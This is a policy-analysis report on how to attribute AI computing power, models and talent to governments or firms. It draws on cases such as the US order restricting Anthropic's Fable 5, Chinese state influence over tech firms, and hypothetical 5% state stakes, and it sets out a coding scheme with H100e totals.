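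The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 it allowed trusted organisations on a list to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It lifted the remaining controls on Fable 5 on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Access returned on July 1, nearly three weeks after the order.

#### Was there an export to control?

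The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to foreigners of every nationality.

A larger problem is that people who use a model through the internet receive only its answers, never its weights. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but the department had said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. It had also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought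 existing law didn't clearly cover such access.

The government had two possible arguments. A foreign laboratory could query a model millions of times and train its own model on the outputs, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Rozenshtein also suggested that some outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology. Neither argument easily supports this order, because the letter applied to whole models, not to particular outputs.

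Legion Legaltech, a customer, filed a lawsuit on June 23 that might have settled the question, but the government lifted the controls a week later. As with Truman's seizure of the steel mills, the order had its main effect before a court could rule on it. An analyst should therefore record court review separately from how quickly a government can act, since a right to sue may do little to prevent a short intervention.

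#### From one order to informal licensing

The action may also have affected companies that received no order. On June 26 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework for sharing new models with the government had become voluntary in name only, because companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's wording supports this view. He said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

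Against this, Trump's executive order of June 2 expressly ruled out a mandatory licensing system. Just Security, a legal-policy site, argued that courts would quickly block a permit system with no basis in statute. But a court can block a system only if someone challenges it, and both laboratories complied.

In October, Conner followed up the Center for American Progress article with *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which pointed out that the government still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. The evidence supports describing the government as having "informal power to delay releases" rather than "licensing authority", which would imply a settled legal power that the government hasn't demonstrated.

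#### Stopping a model is different from using it

None of this gave the government the use of Anthropic's computing power. If Fable 5 had been running on 50,000 H100e when Anthropic withdrew it, the company could have switched all of those chips to its other models, which the order didn't affect. The government had the equivalent of a veto over release. To get the capability for itself, it would have needed a contract, a priority order or a seizure, along with people who could run the model.

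A veto can still be a strong bargaining tool. When access returned, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Only the compute allocation in this episode could add H100e to a public total by user, once its size is known. Anthropic described the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so the order may not have caused all of them.

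Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees the dispute as part of a wider shift from regulating objects, such as chips and weights, to regulating who may use a capability. If that shift continues, governments will have more power over AI, but a count of who holds the hardware won't show it. A separate column for vetoes over release would record this power without changing who is counted as holding the chips.

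### If every state can command its firms

These cases illustrate the main objection to counting a firm's AI capability as public because the state can command the firm in a crisis. Nearly every state has laws that allow this, so the criterion would make almost all AI capability public.

An analyst could try to fix the criterion by excluding powers that are slow, disputed or hard to use. That would at least separate an order for existing computing services from an order to train a new model. But the analyst would have to judge how each law might work in a crisis that hasn't happened, and a small change in those judgements could move millions of H100e between the totals for firms and governments.

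A stricter rule is to count only capacity that a company has promised in advance and the government has practised using. The US Civil Reserve Air Fleet is a good test of this rule because it has existed since the early 1950s and the government has used it in emergencies.

#### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

Airlines that join the fleet sign contracts promising particular aircraft to the military in a crisis. In return, they can compete for the military's peacetime passenger and cargo business. They must also have at least four crews for each aircraft they promise. The military can call on the fleet in three stages:

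- Stage I covers a regional crisis or a humanitarian emergency.
- Stage II covers a major regional war.
- Stage III covers national mobilization.

The head of US Transportation Command activates a stage with the defense secretary's approval. Airlines then have about 24 to 48 hours after receiving a mission to make an aircraft ready. The military decides where the aircraft go, while the airlines keep operating and maintaining them with their own crews. The contracts settle these terms in advance, along with what the airlines receive.

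The government activated Stage I in August 1990 and Stage II in January 1991 for the Gulf War. It activated Stage I again in 2003 for the invasion of Iraq and in August 2021 for the evacuation from Afghanistan. None of these reached Stage III. Peacetime military flights also give airlines regular practice, so the government has good evidence that the system works at the lower stages.

In 2021 the fleet contained about 450 aircraft from 24 airlines, and the government called up 18 of them from six airlines. Those 18 aircraft carried evacuees onward from safe locations outside Afghanistan, while military aircraft flew into Kabul. The same reserve could therefore give an analyst several totals:

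| What the analyst counts | Aircraft in August 2021 |
|---|---|
| Aircraft a broad emergency law might reach | Most of the US airline fleet, several thousand |
| Aircraft that airlines had promised | About 450 |
| Aircraft the government called up | 18 |

The stricter rule works well here. It cuts the total from thousands of aircraft to about 450, a number outsiders can check against contracts, and it separates airlines that have joined from those that haven't. But 450 is a maximum, because many of those aircraft would be available only at Stage III.

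The same rule would be easy to apply to AI if governments made similar agreements. Suppose a cloud company with 100,000 H100e promised a total of 5,000 at Stage I, 20,000 by Stage II and 40,000 by Stage III. A count of promised capacity would record 40,000, though the government would use none of it in normal times. If the company had rehearsed only the first two stages, a count of capacity both promised and rehearsed would record 20,000.

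A data centre may be harder to hand over than an aircraft. A cargo plane can carry military equipment one day and parcels the next, but the government's models and data might need secure facilities that an ordinary commercial site doesn't have. A signed promise would be weak evidence that the government could command the data centre in practice unless the company had shown in rehearsals that it could move its customers off the machines, load the government's software and keep the site secure.

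However, the stricter rule counts only rehearsed promises, so it would have recorded zero for both British Steel and Anthropic. British Steel had not promised its furnaces to anyone, and Anthropic hadn't agreed in advance to withdraw Fable 5, yet both governments got what they ordered. The rule gives a sensible minimum for what a government could command, but not the maximum.

The main public total should leave out unused emergency powers, with promised capacity listed on a separate line. If a government activates the promise or takes over a site, the capacity it directs should count as public by user from that date. The national-accounts test treats golden shares in much the same way. For the cloud company above, a Stage I activation would move 5,000 H100e into the public total by user until the crisis ended.

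## Detecting influence without formal rights, in the United States and China

Governments can also get what they want from companies without invoking an emergency law or using shareholder rights. In March 2009, the US government forced out Rick Wagoner, the chief executive of General Motors (GM), by threatening to withhold bailout money. It didn't acquire its 60% stake in GM until that June, so counting its shares in March would not have revealed this influence.

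Counting shares can also exaggerate influence. In March 2010, SASAC, the agency that holds the Chinese state's shares in its largest national companies, ordered 78 of them to leave the property business. By December 2012, fewer than a quarter had left, and many had expanded their property business.

Both cases appear in Milhaupt and Zheng's *Beyond Ownership* (2015), a law review article that questions how much ownership reveals about Chinese companies. Even if ownership reveals little, treating every Chinese company as part of the state would be a mistake, because a Chinese company may obey officials, bargain with them or ignore them.

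### Beyond ownership

Milhaupt and Zheng argue that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned companies, and more control over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest.

Their evidence about state-owned companies is mostly about managers who kept money or ignored instructions. The state collected no dividends from these companies between 1994 and 2007. After it started collecting them, it returned most of the money, including more than 92% of what the largest national companies paid in 2012. SASAC also planned to merge about two dozen smaller companies into a new holding company, but after a year it had transferred only one.

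Private companies, in turn, had many of the links to the state that people expect of state-owned ones:

- **Political posts.** The founders or controllers of 95 of the 100 largest private companies, and of eight of the ten largest internet companies, were current or former members of party or state bodies such as legislatures.
- **Subsidies.** The carmaker Geely received $141 million in 2011, over half of its net profit that year.
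- **Informal orders.** In 2010 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, told cooking-oil producers to freeze their prices for four months. They complied, although cooking oil was not among the few products whose prices the agency could legally set.

The 95% figure is weak evidence of control. It includes former members and members of local bodies, and Milhaupt and Zheng themselves call the powers of these bodies largely symbolic. It also leaves only five companies without such members to compare with the other 95.

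They explain the links as "capture", in which companies win favours by aligning themselves with political leaders' goals. If they are right, a founder's seat in a legislature may show the company's influence over officials as well as officials' influence over the company.

Their argument about state-owned companies is also limited, because the Communist Party and SASAC still appoint and rotate these companies' top executives, which is strong evidence of control under the national-accounts test. A government can control a company even if the company's managers sometimes disobey it. State-owned companies should therefore stay classified as public unless there is evidence that someone else sets their general policy.

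### Party-state capitalism

A later account gives the Communist Party a larger role. In *Party-state capitalism in China*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue that the party's political survival now takes priority over economic development. They say the party-state increasingly disciplines private companies and expects entrepreneurs to follow the party line. Rithmire (2020) identifies three signs of this model: the party-state expands into markets, the functions and interests of state and private owners blend, and dealings with foreign businesses become politicised.

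Party committees inside companies are the most visible part of this system. The party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three members work, and Chinese company law requires companies to support the organisation's activities. The party reported that 1.9 million private companies, or 73%, had such organisations in 2017. The 73% can't be a share of all private companies, because it implies a total of about 2.6 million and China had more than 20 million registered.

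The party's constitution also gives the committees different powers in state-owned and private companies. In state-owned companies, they have a leading role and a say over major decisions. In private companies, they are supposed to promote party policy and to guide and supervise the company's compliance with the law, but the constitution doesn't give them the power to run the business. The secretary of a private company's committee may also be one of its executives, who could use the post to protect the company. An analyst should therefore look for a rule that sends business decisions to the committee first, or a case in which the committee changed such a decision.

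The crackdown on technology companies in 2020 and 2021 is better evidence of state power, because it changed what companies did:

- In November 2020, regulators stopped the share listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised them in public.
- In April 2021, the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion.
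- In July 2021, regulators removed the ride-hailing company Didi's app from Chinese app stores, days after it listed its shares in New York. Didi later left the New York exchange.

These actions show that the state could impose enormous costs on private companies. But regulators imposed them from outside, which would hardly have been necessary if officials had already been running the companies.

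### Evidence that companies resist and bargain

Scholars who stress companies' autonomy point to conflicts between companies and regulators. Didi, for example, reportedly went ahead with its listing after regulators suggested a delay. A company under close state direction would have waited, although Didi's punishment probably made other companies more cautious.

Scott Kennedy's *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005) documents how companies also try to change policy by pressing officials over rules that affect them. Yue Hou's *The Private Sector in Public Office* (2019) argues that entrepreneurs seek seats in local legislatures to deter officials from demanding bribes and other payments. A study that Milhaupt and Zheng cite supports this explanation. It found that entrepreneurs were less likely to enter politics where market institutions were stronger, a pattern that would be less likely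 if the state mainly used seats to direct companies.

Rizhao Steel, a private steelmaker, is harder to classify. In 2009 a state-owned rival agreed to buy 67% of it under a provincial plan, although Rizhao's owner, Du Shuanghua, had repeatedly objected. Milhaupt and Zheng treat the takeover as complete, but Du still appears in their list of the 100 largest private companies in 2013. The state may have forced him to sign without gaining full control of the company.

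InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites a September report that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and another AI developer, Moonshot, on suspicion of passing users' requests to Anthropic's Claude model. If the report is right, the regulator didn't already know what happened inside two of the country's leading laboratories.

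The party-state and autonomy accounts disagree less than they seem to, because the state can punish almost any Chinese company, yet companies still make most of their own decisions and sometimes defy officials. The party-state account is more convincing about what the state could do, while the autonomy account offers better evidence about who sets general policy in an ordinary year.

### A four-part test for direction

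An analyst can test for state direction by asking four questions about a particular decision:

1. Is there a documented request from the state?
2. Did the company change its decision?
3. Did the change cost the company anything?
4. Did similar companies without the same tie to the state act differently?

For Wagoner's removal from GM, the answer to each question is yes. The government asked him to leave, he did, and the company lost a chief executive its board had backed. Ford, which took no bailout, kept its chief executive. The government therefore directed this decision through the bailout money.

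The third question matters because a company rarely pays to do what it already wanted to do. The fourth helps show whether the state acted through a tie to one company or through rules for a whole industry. Together, the answers separate direction from three other explanations:

| Explanation | Did the state ask? | Did the company change course? | Did it bear a cost? | What did similar companies without the tie do? |
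|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction through a tie | Yes | Yes | Yes | Something different |
| Ordinary regulation | Yes, often by a published rule | Yes | Often | The same thing |
| Shared interest | Perhaps | No | No | Often the same thing |
| Lobbying | No, the company asked | No, the state did | No, it hoped to gain | They may have lobbied too |

The cooking-oil price freeze passes the first three parts of the test but not the fourth, because the order went to the main producers as a group. It shows that the state had informal power over an industry, but not that it had special influence over one company.

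Claims of state direction need checking because companies sometimes benefit from making them. When American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C producers for fixing prices, the producers replied that their government had compelled them to do it, and China's commerce ministry supported them. A US district court rejected this defence in 2011 after examining the wording of Chinese rules. In 2021 an appeals court concluded from the same evidence that Chinese law had required the price fixing, and ordered the case dismissed.

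The test will also miss influence when a company does what it expects officials to want before anyone asks. Requests are also easier to document in the United States than in China, because lawsuits, company filings and congressional hearings reveal many of them. If no request by Chinese officials is public, the answer to the first question should be "unknown", not "no".

Passing the test once doesn't establish that the state controls a company. The analyst also needs evidence that the state directs the company's general policy, such as which models it trains and whom it serves.

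### Intel's call to the Commerce Secretary

In August 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before announcing a $15 billion share sale. The government decided not to buy the new shares, but Lutnick approved of the plan, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026). Semafor relied on anonymous sources, and Intel and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

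The government's shares gave it no right to approve the sale, so the call shows that Tan cared about Lutnick's opinion, but not that Lutnick directed Intel. There is no known request from the government, Intel went ahead with its plan, and the call did Intel no obvious harm. Companies often consult large investors before selling shares, especially investors who might buy more.

It would help to know whether Intel would have cancelled the sale if Lutnick had objected, and whether Google consulted him before its own recent share sale, which Semafor describes as the only larger one of its kind. Google has no such state shareholder, so if it also consulted him, Intel's call would look like ordinary caution by a company that depends on government policy.

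The events of August 2025 are stronger evidence. President Trump publicly demanded Tan's resignation, but Tan kept his job, so that request fails the second part of the test. Later that month, Intel agreed to give the government shares. Trump said he had asked for the stake, and that Tan had come to the meeting wanting to keep his job.

The Intel agreement passes most of the test. Trump described the request himself, and Intel gave up shares for money from a grant it had already won. The cost to Intel is harder to measure because the deal also removed some of the grant's conditions. For comparison, the administration didn't take shares at that time in TSMC or Micron, which had won large grants under the same law.

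The government thus probably directed an important financing decision at Intel before it owned any shares. Its leverage came from grant money it had not yet paid and from the president's public attack. This is evidence that the state influenced Intel in 2025, but not that the resulting stake lets officials run the company.

### The government's share of Nvidia's China sales

The US government owns no significant stake in Nvidia, but it has claimed part of the company's revenue from China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in return for export licences, according to The Washington Times (2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes how Trump announced in December that he would allow sales of more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, for a 25% fee.

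The US government collects the fee through an import tariff. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that a presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere. The US Constitution bans taxes on exports, which helps explain this unusual method. Industry executives told Williams, Acton and colleagues (*US government to take 25% cut of AMD, NVIDIA AI sales*, 2026) that the tariff was meant to protect the arrangement from legal challenges.

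Transcripts of a congressional hearing, released on December 4, 2026, show that the administration and Nvidia bargained over the government's share of revenue from China chips. According to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026), the administration had once asked for 50%, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said he had proposed 15% and eventually accepted 25%.

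A share of revenue can be worth much more than the same share of profit. If a chip sold for $100 and cost $40 to make and sell, a fee of 25% of revenue would take 42% of the $60 profit. An analyst who looked only at the shareholder register would miss the fee.

But the fee isn't evidence that the state directs Nvidia. The request is documented, and the fee costs Nvidia money compared with selling freely. But the arrangement also allowed sales that the earlier export ban had blocked, and Nvidia had lobbied for those sales. AMD faced the same fee, so the terms depended on the product and its destination, not on a special tie to Nvidia. The arrangement combines regulation with a tax.

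The US government has licensed the export of nearly 580,000 H200 chips to Chinese buyers, according to BigGo Finance. An H200 has the same peak computing rate as an H100, so this is about 580,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Through export licensing, the US government decides which country's companies may hold this capacity, but that doesn't make the chips the property of either government.

It is less clear why Nvidia later stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the company announced the halt in November 2026, after selling $2.4 billion of the chips in the latest quarter. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) added that Nvidia had left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast.

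Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). He could mean that Nvidia stopped the sales to follow the US government's unstated wishes, but the Chinese government also restricts these purchases. Without a documented request, an analyst can't attribute the halt to either government.

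### Travel limits on Chinese AI staff

*China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (ThePrint, May 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reported that some top AI staff at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state-owned companies. The newer lists of restricted people reportedly depended on a person's importance to the country, not just on their employer or seniority.

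By late September, officials had told some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children needed approval to travel too, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). The limits were not a complete travel ban, and it was unclear how many families they covered.

The evidence for these lists comes from anonymous sources, though a published regulation supports part of the account. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that since September 15, China has been able to bar citizens from leaving if they break its rules on technology trade and endanger "industrial or technological security". But the reported lists cover people whom officials consider important, whether or not they have broken any rules.

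The travel limits probably pass the first three parts of the test. Officials reportedly told people to seek approval, those people could no longer travel freely, and their employers may find it harder to recruit. Under the fourth part, the limits look like regulation, because similar ones apply at state-owned companies, universities and private companies. DeepSeek's small group of state investors doesn't appear to be the reason for the limits.

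Travel limits on DeepSeek's staff give the government real power when a comparison counts skilled staff, because it can keep researchers in the country, much as a veto over a company's sale can keep its technology there. But they don't let officials choose which model a researcher works on. DeepSeek's staff should therefore remain in the private column, with a note about the travel limits.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

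China's intervention over Manus had a larger effect. Manus is an AI agent that can do tasks such as coding and market research. The company behind it began in China, then closed its offices there in July 2025 and moved to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion.

In March 2026, the NDRC summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them and told them they couldn't leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). On April 27, the NDRC prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw. Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the NDRC's statement was one line long.

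Meta said the purchase was lawful but complied with China's order to reverse it. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus announced that it would become independent again to meet "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". It warned that some users might lose data (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

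This case passes the first three parts of the test, since the order is public and reversed a completed purchase at considerable cost. But the order's legal basis was a rule that applies to foreign purchases generally. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that China has reviewed such purchases under its current security rules since 2021, and compares the system to CFIUS reviews in the United States. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks officials disregarded Manus's Singapore headquarters because its technology and founders still had close ties to China.

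The United States has undone completed purchases too. After CFIUS objected, the Chinese company Kunlun sold the American dating app Grindr in 2020, four years after first buying into it. The Manus case differs mainly in that the company had already moved abroad, and that China stopped the founders from leaving while it investigated.

The Chinese state therefore had a veto over who could own Manus. There is no evidence that it chose Manus's products or customers, so the company shouldn't be counted under the Chinese state. Manus also builds its agent on Western companies' models, as Crellin points out, so blocking the sale didn't give China another advanced model.

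### Swapping the country names

People who compare American and Chinese AI often use a different rule for each country. They count a Chinese company as the state's because officials could influence it, but an American company as private because the government owns few of its shares.

Suppose a Chinese platform has no state shareholders and an American laboratory is 5% state-owned. Each has 100,000 H100e, both governments have broad emergency powers, and neither decides its company's general policy. The amount of computing power attributed to each state would be:

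| Rule | Chinese platform | American laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| What the state could command | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| State's share of ownership | 0 | 5,000 |
| What the state controls in ordinary times | 0 | 0 |
| Potential command for China, ownership for America | 100,000 | 5,000 |

The Chinese state looks twenty times stronger only under the last rule. If the companies swapped countries and nothing else changed, the platform's figure would fall from 100,000 to zero and the laboratory's would rise from 5,000 to 100,000.

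An analyst can check for a double standard by swapping the country names in the reason for a classification and seeing whether the conclusion still seems right. In 2025, for example, the US Army made senior technology executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir officers in its reserve. If China's army had given similar posts to executives at Alibaba and DeepSeek, many observers would probably have taken this as proof of military control. In either country, such appointments are good evidence of a close relationship, but not of who runs the companies.

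The same check works on informal orders. In 1962, President Kennedy publicly pressed American steelmakers to reverse a price rise, and they did so within days. An analyst who treats China's cooking-oil price freeze as proof that the producers belonged to the state would have to conclude that the steelmakers did too.

Some decisions can reasonably depend on potential influence. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that when the US government banned DeepSeek from federal agencies in October 2026, it cited servers in China and the possibility that the Chinese government could obtain sensitive data. An agency protecting secrets can act on that possibility before any leak occurs. A European ministry could have a similar worry about American cloud companies, because a 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data that those companies store abroad, but that worry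 wouldn't justify counting Microsoft's chips as the US government's.

Governments have increasingly treated Chinese companies as security risks. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai note in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* that in just three years the European Commission went from seeing Chinese companies' business in Europe as a mutual benefit to seeing it as a major security liability. Using such policies as evidence of state control risks circular reasoning, because the policies may rest on assumptions about Chinese companies.

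Equal treatment can produce different results for the two countries. Chinese courts give companies less protection than American courts do, and an analyst can account for this with a general rule, such as giving more weight to a state's informal requests where companies can't challenge them in court. The rule might affect more Chinese companies than American ones, but it would also apply to a company in Abu Dhabi or to an American company whose case no court would hear in time.

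## Recording the classification and computing the totals

An analyst can't add up phrases such as "private, with possible state control", although they describe a company well. To compute totals, the analyst needs a record with separate fields for ownership, votes, funding and crisis powers. Readers can then use the ownership field if they want to know who profits, or the crisis powers field if they are worried about a war, without classifying every company again.

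Each record should cover one asset rather than a whole company. OpenAI needs one record for its models, which it owns, and another for its computing power, nearly all of which it rents.

### The record and its codes

| Field | What it records | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The capability at issue | C computing power; M trained models; P chip production; S skilled staff |
| Owner | Who owns the asset | G government; F the named firm; O other private parties |
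| Operator | Who runs it | As for owner |
| User | Who uses it or its output | As for owner |
| State cash flow | The state's share of profits and sale value | 0 none known; 1 under 10%; 2 from 10% to 50%; 3 over 50% |
| State votes | The state's share of votes in normal times | As for cash flow |
| Special rights | Anything beyond ordinary votes | 0 none known; V veto; B directors the state nominated; L votes pledged to the board; W warrants; E extra votes if the firm is in difficulty |
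| Public funding | The state's share of the asset's cost | 0 none known; 1 up to 25%; 2 over 25% |
| Crisis powers | What emergency law allows | D priority orders; R requisition |
| Evidence | The best source for the state's ties | 1 law, contract, filing or court record; 2 press report or estimate; 3 inference |
| Date | The latest month the evidence describes | Year and month |
| Confidence | How sure the analyst is about who has control | H high; M medium; L low |

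A question mark means the answer is unknown, and a dash means the field doesn't apply. An analyst should enter a zero only after looking where a state tie would normally appear, such as a shareholder register, and finding none. The analyst should also record the amount of the asset, with its unit and its own date, because a company's computing power can quadruple in a year while its shareholders stay the same.

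Epoch AI publishes about half of these fields in its table of AI supercomputers. Its entry for El Capitan lists the US Department of Energy as the owner, the government and scientific researchers as users, and November 18, 2024 as the date the machine began operating. The table has no fields for votes or special rights.

Epoch AI's certainty grade rates how likely it is that a machine exists in roughly the form described. The sector label can be doubtful even when the machine certainly exists, so the classification needs its own confidence grade.

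Below are the codes for seven holders. The last row gives the analyst's judgement of who sets general policy for the asset.

| Field | Frontier | Intel | OpenAI | Anthropic | SMIC | Zhipu | Rapidus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | C | P | C | C | P | M | P |
| Owner | G | F, O | O | O | F | F | F |
| Operator | O | F | O | O | F | ? | F |
| User | G, O | F, O | F | F | O | F, O | – |
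| State cash flow | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | ? | 3 |
| State votes | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | ? | 2 |
| Special rights | – | L, W | 0 | 0 | B | ? | V, E |
| Public funding | 2 | ? | 0 | 0 | ? | ? | 2 |
| Crisis powers | – | D, R | D | D | R | ? | ? |
| Evidence | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Date | 2026-12 | 2026-08 | 2026-07 | 2026-07 | 2026-06 | 2025-04 | 2026-06 |
| Confidence | H | H | H | H | M | M | L |
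| Control | G | F | F | F | G | F | F |

Intel, SMIC and Rapidus are marked P because they hold chip production capacity, not frontier models. Production should be totalled separately from computing power because a chip factory can't train a model, and its owner may sell every chip to somebody else. Combining the two would also count many chips twice, as factory output and as data centre hardware. Rapidus has no user code because it is still working towards mass production.

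OpenAI and Anthropic are each recorded as zero for state ownership because a proposed stake doesn't count as ownership. By July 2026, OpenAI had only discussed a government stake, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed one with the White House.

Zhipu's six question marks are a good reason to look for its final prospectus. Its founders hold a quarter of the votes, which is still decent evidence that they run the company, so its confidence grade is medium rather than low. Rapidus has the lowest grade, even though its terms are better known, because the state's vetoes over senior appointments make the judgement close.

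### The five laboratories' computing power

The codes say nothing about size. For that, the best public figures are Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing power five American laboratories were using for research, training and running their models in December 2025:

| Laboratory | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | 5% of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 87,150 |
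| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 79,150 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 59,500 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 49,800 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 30,750 |
| **Total** | **6,127,000** | | **306,350** |

The figures come from the Epoch AI release of September 3, 2026, and anyone who reuses them should check its changelog for a later version.

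Some of the estimates are much better supported than others. OpenAI disclosed that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Epoch AI converted that into a number of chips based on the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million H100e, which is close to the estimate based on power.

The figure for Anthropic is based on an internal memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI used a wider margin of error because OpenAI could have been wrong or had reasons to make a rival look small or large. At about 865 H100e per megawatt, 1,377 megawatts is 1.19 million H100e.

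The numbers for Google and Meta depend on a guess about how each company divides its chips. Google had about 3.42 million H100e running, and Epoch AI assigned 46% of that to DeepMind, with a range from 32% to 67%. The rest went to cloud customers and other Google products. Meta's laboratory got about half of Meta's running chips, because Meta also needs chips to recommend posts and choose advertisements. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, since most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres in Memphis.

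The low ends of the five ranges add up to 4.3 million H100e, and the high ends add up to 8.8 million. But the total would reach either figure only if all five estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the total would be very roughly between 5.2 and 7.5 million. The errors probably aren't fully independent, because several of the estimates share assumptions about how long new chips take to install.

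Even the whole 6.1 million H100e used by the five laboratories would be only 38% of the world's computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI put that total at around 16 million H100e, assuming that chips take about three months to install.

### A 5% stake under three rules

Suppose a government held 5% of each laboratory. This is hypothetical, partly because DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of larger companies and have no shares of their own. But Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting a similar arrangement, in which leading AI companies would each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds.

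The table shows how much computing power the government would get under each rule, and what would happen if its stakes were larger:

| Rule | 5% stakes | 49% stakes | 51% stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to shares | 306,350 | 3,002,230 | 3,124,770 |
| Majority control | 0 | 0 | 6,127,000 |
| Crisis command, at most | 6,127,000 | 6,127,000 | 6,127,000 |

With 5% stakes, the public total could correctly be calculated as zero, 306,000 or 6.1 million H100e. The total under crisis command is the same in every column because it doesn't depend on shares.

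The majority rule is the most sensitive to small changes in ownership. Increasing the stakes from 49% to 51% adds about 123,000 H100e to the proportional count but 6.1 million to the control count. A 49% shareholder with no large rival would usually control the company already. An analyst should therefore use the majority rule only as a first pass, then look closely at any holding near 50%.

#### What the 306,350 describes

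The proportional figure measures the government's interest in the laboratories' profits, expressed in chips. It isn't computing power that officials could use.

The US government owns the El Capitan supercomputer, and the Department of Energy can decide what runs on all of it. Epoch AI puts its computing power at about 44,000 H100e. If an analyst added El Capitan to the proportional figure, "public" computing power would come to about 350,000 H100e, but the government could use only an eighth of it. A reader who saw only the total would overestimate how much computing power the government could use.

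For OpenAI and Anthropic, the proportional figure is an odd measure even of wealth. Their shareholders have a claim on what the companies earn with rented chips, but if the chips were sold, the money would go to the cloud companies that own them.

### Why owners and users need separate totals

Cloud companies own most of the hardware that makes up the total of 6.1 million H100e. According to Epoch AI, they own virtually all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and DeepMind uses chips owned by Google, which is also a cloud company. Together these three laboratories account for 4.5 million H100e, or 74% of the total. Most of the rest belongs to Meta and SpaceXAI.

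Adding a list of owners to a list of users would therefore count most of these chips twice. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, including chips that weren't running yet. Listing Google with 4.98 million and DeepMind with 1.58 million would give a total of 6.56 million, although Google had no additional chips.

State stakes can cause the same error and make it harder to notice. Suppose a government owns 5% of Oracle and 5% of OpenAI, and Oracle rents 100,000 H100e to OpenAI. The government gets 5,000 H100e through Oracle if we count by owner, or 5,000 through OpenAI if we count by user. An analyst who added the two figures would credit the government with 10,000, even though its stakes are claims on two companies' profits from the same chips.

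The choice also affects which company matters most. If the hypothetical 5% stakes were in the parent companies and the analyst counted by owner:

- Google would contribute about 249,000 H100e;
- Meta would contribute about 115,000;
- SpaceXAI would contribute about 31,000, if it owned everything it used;
- OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute almost nothing.

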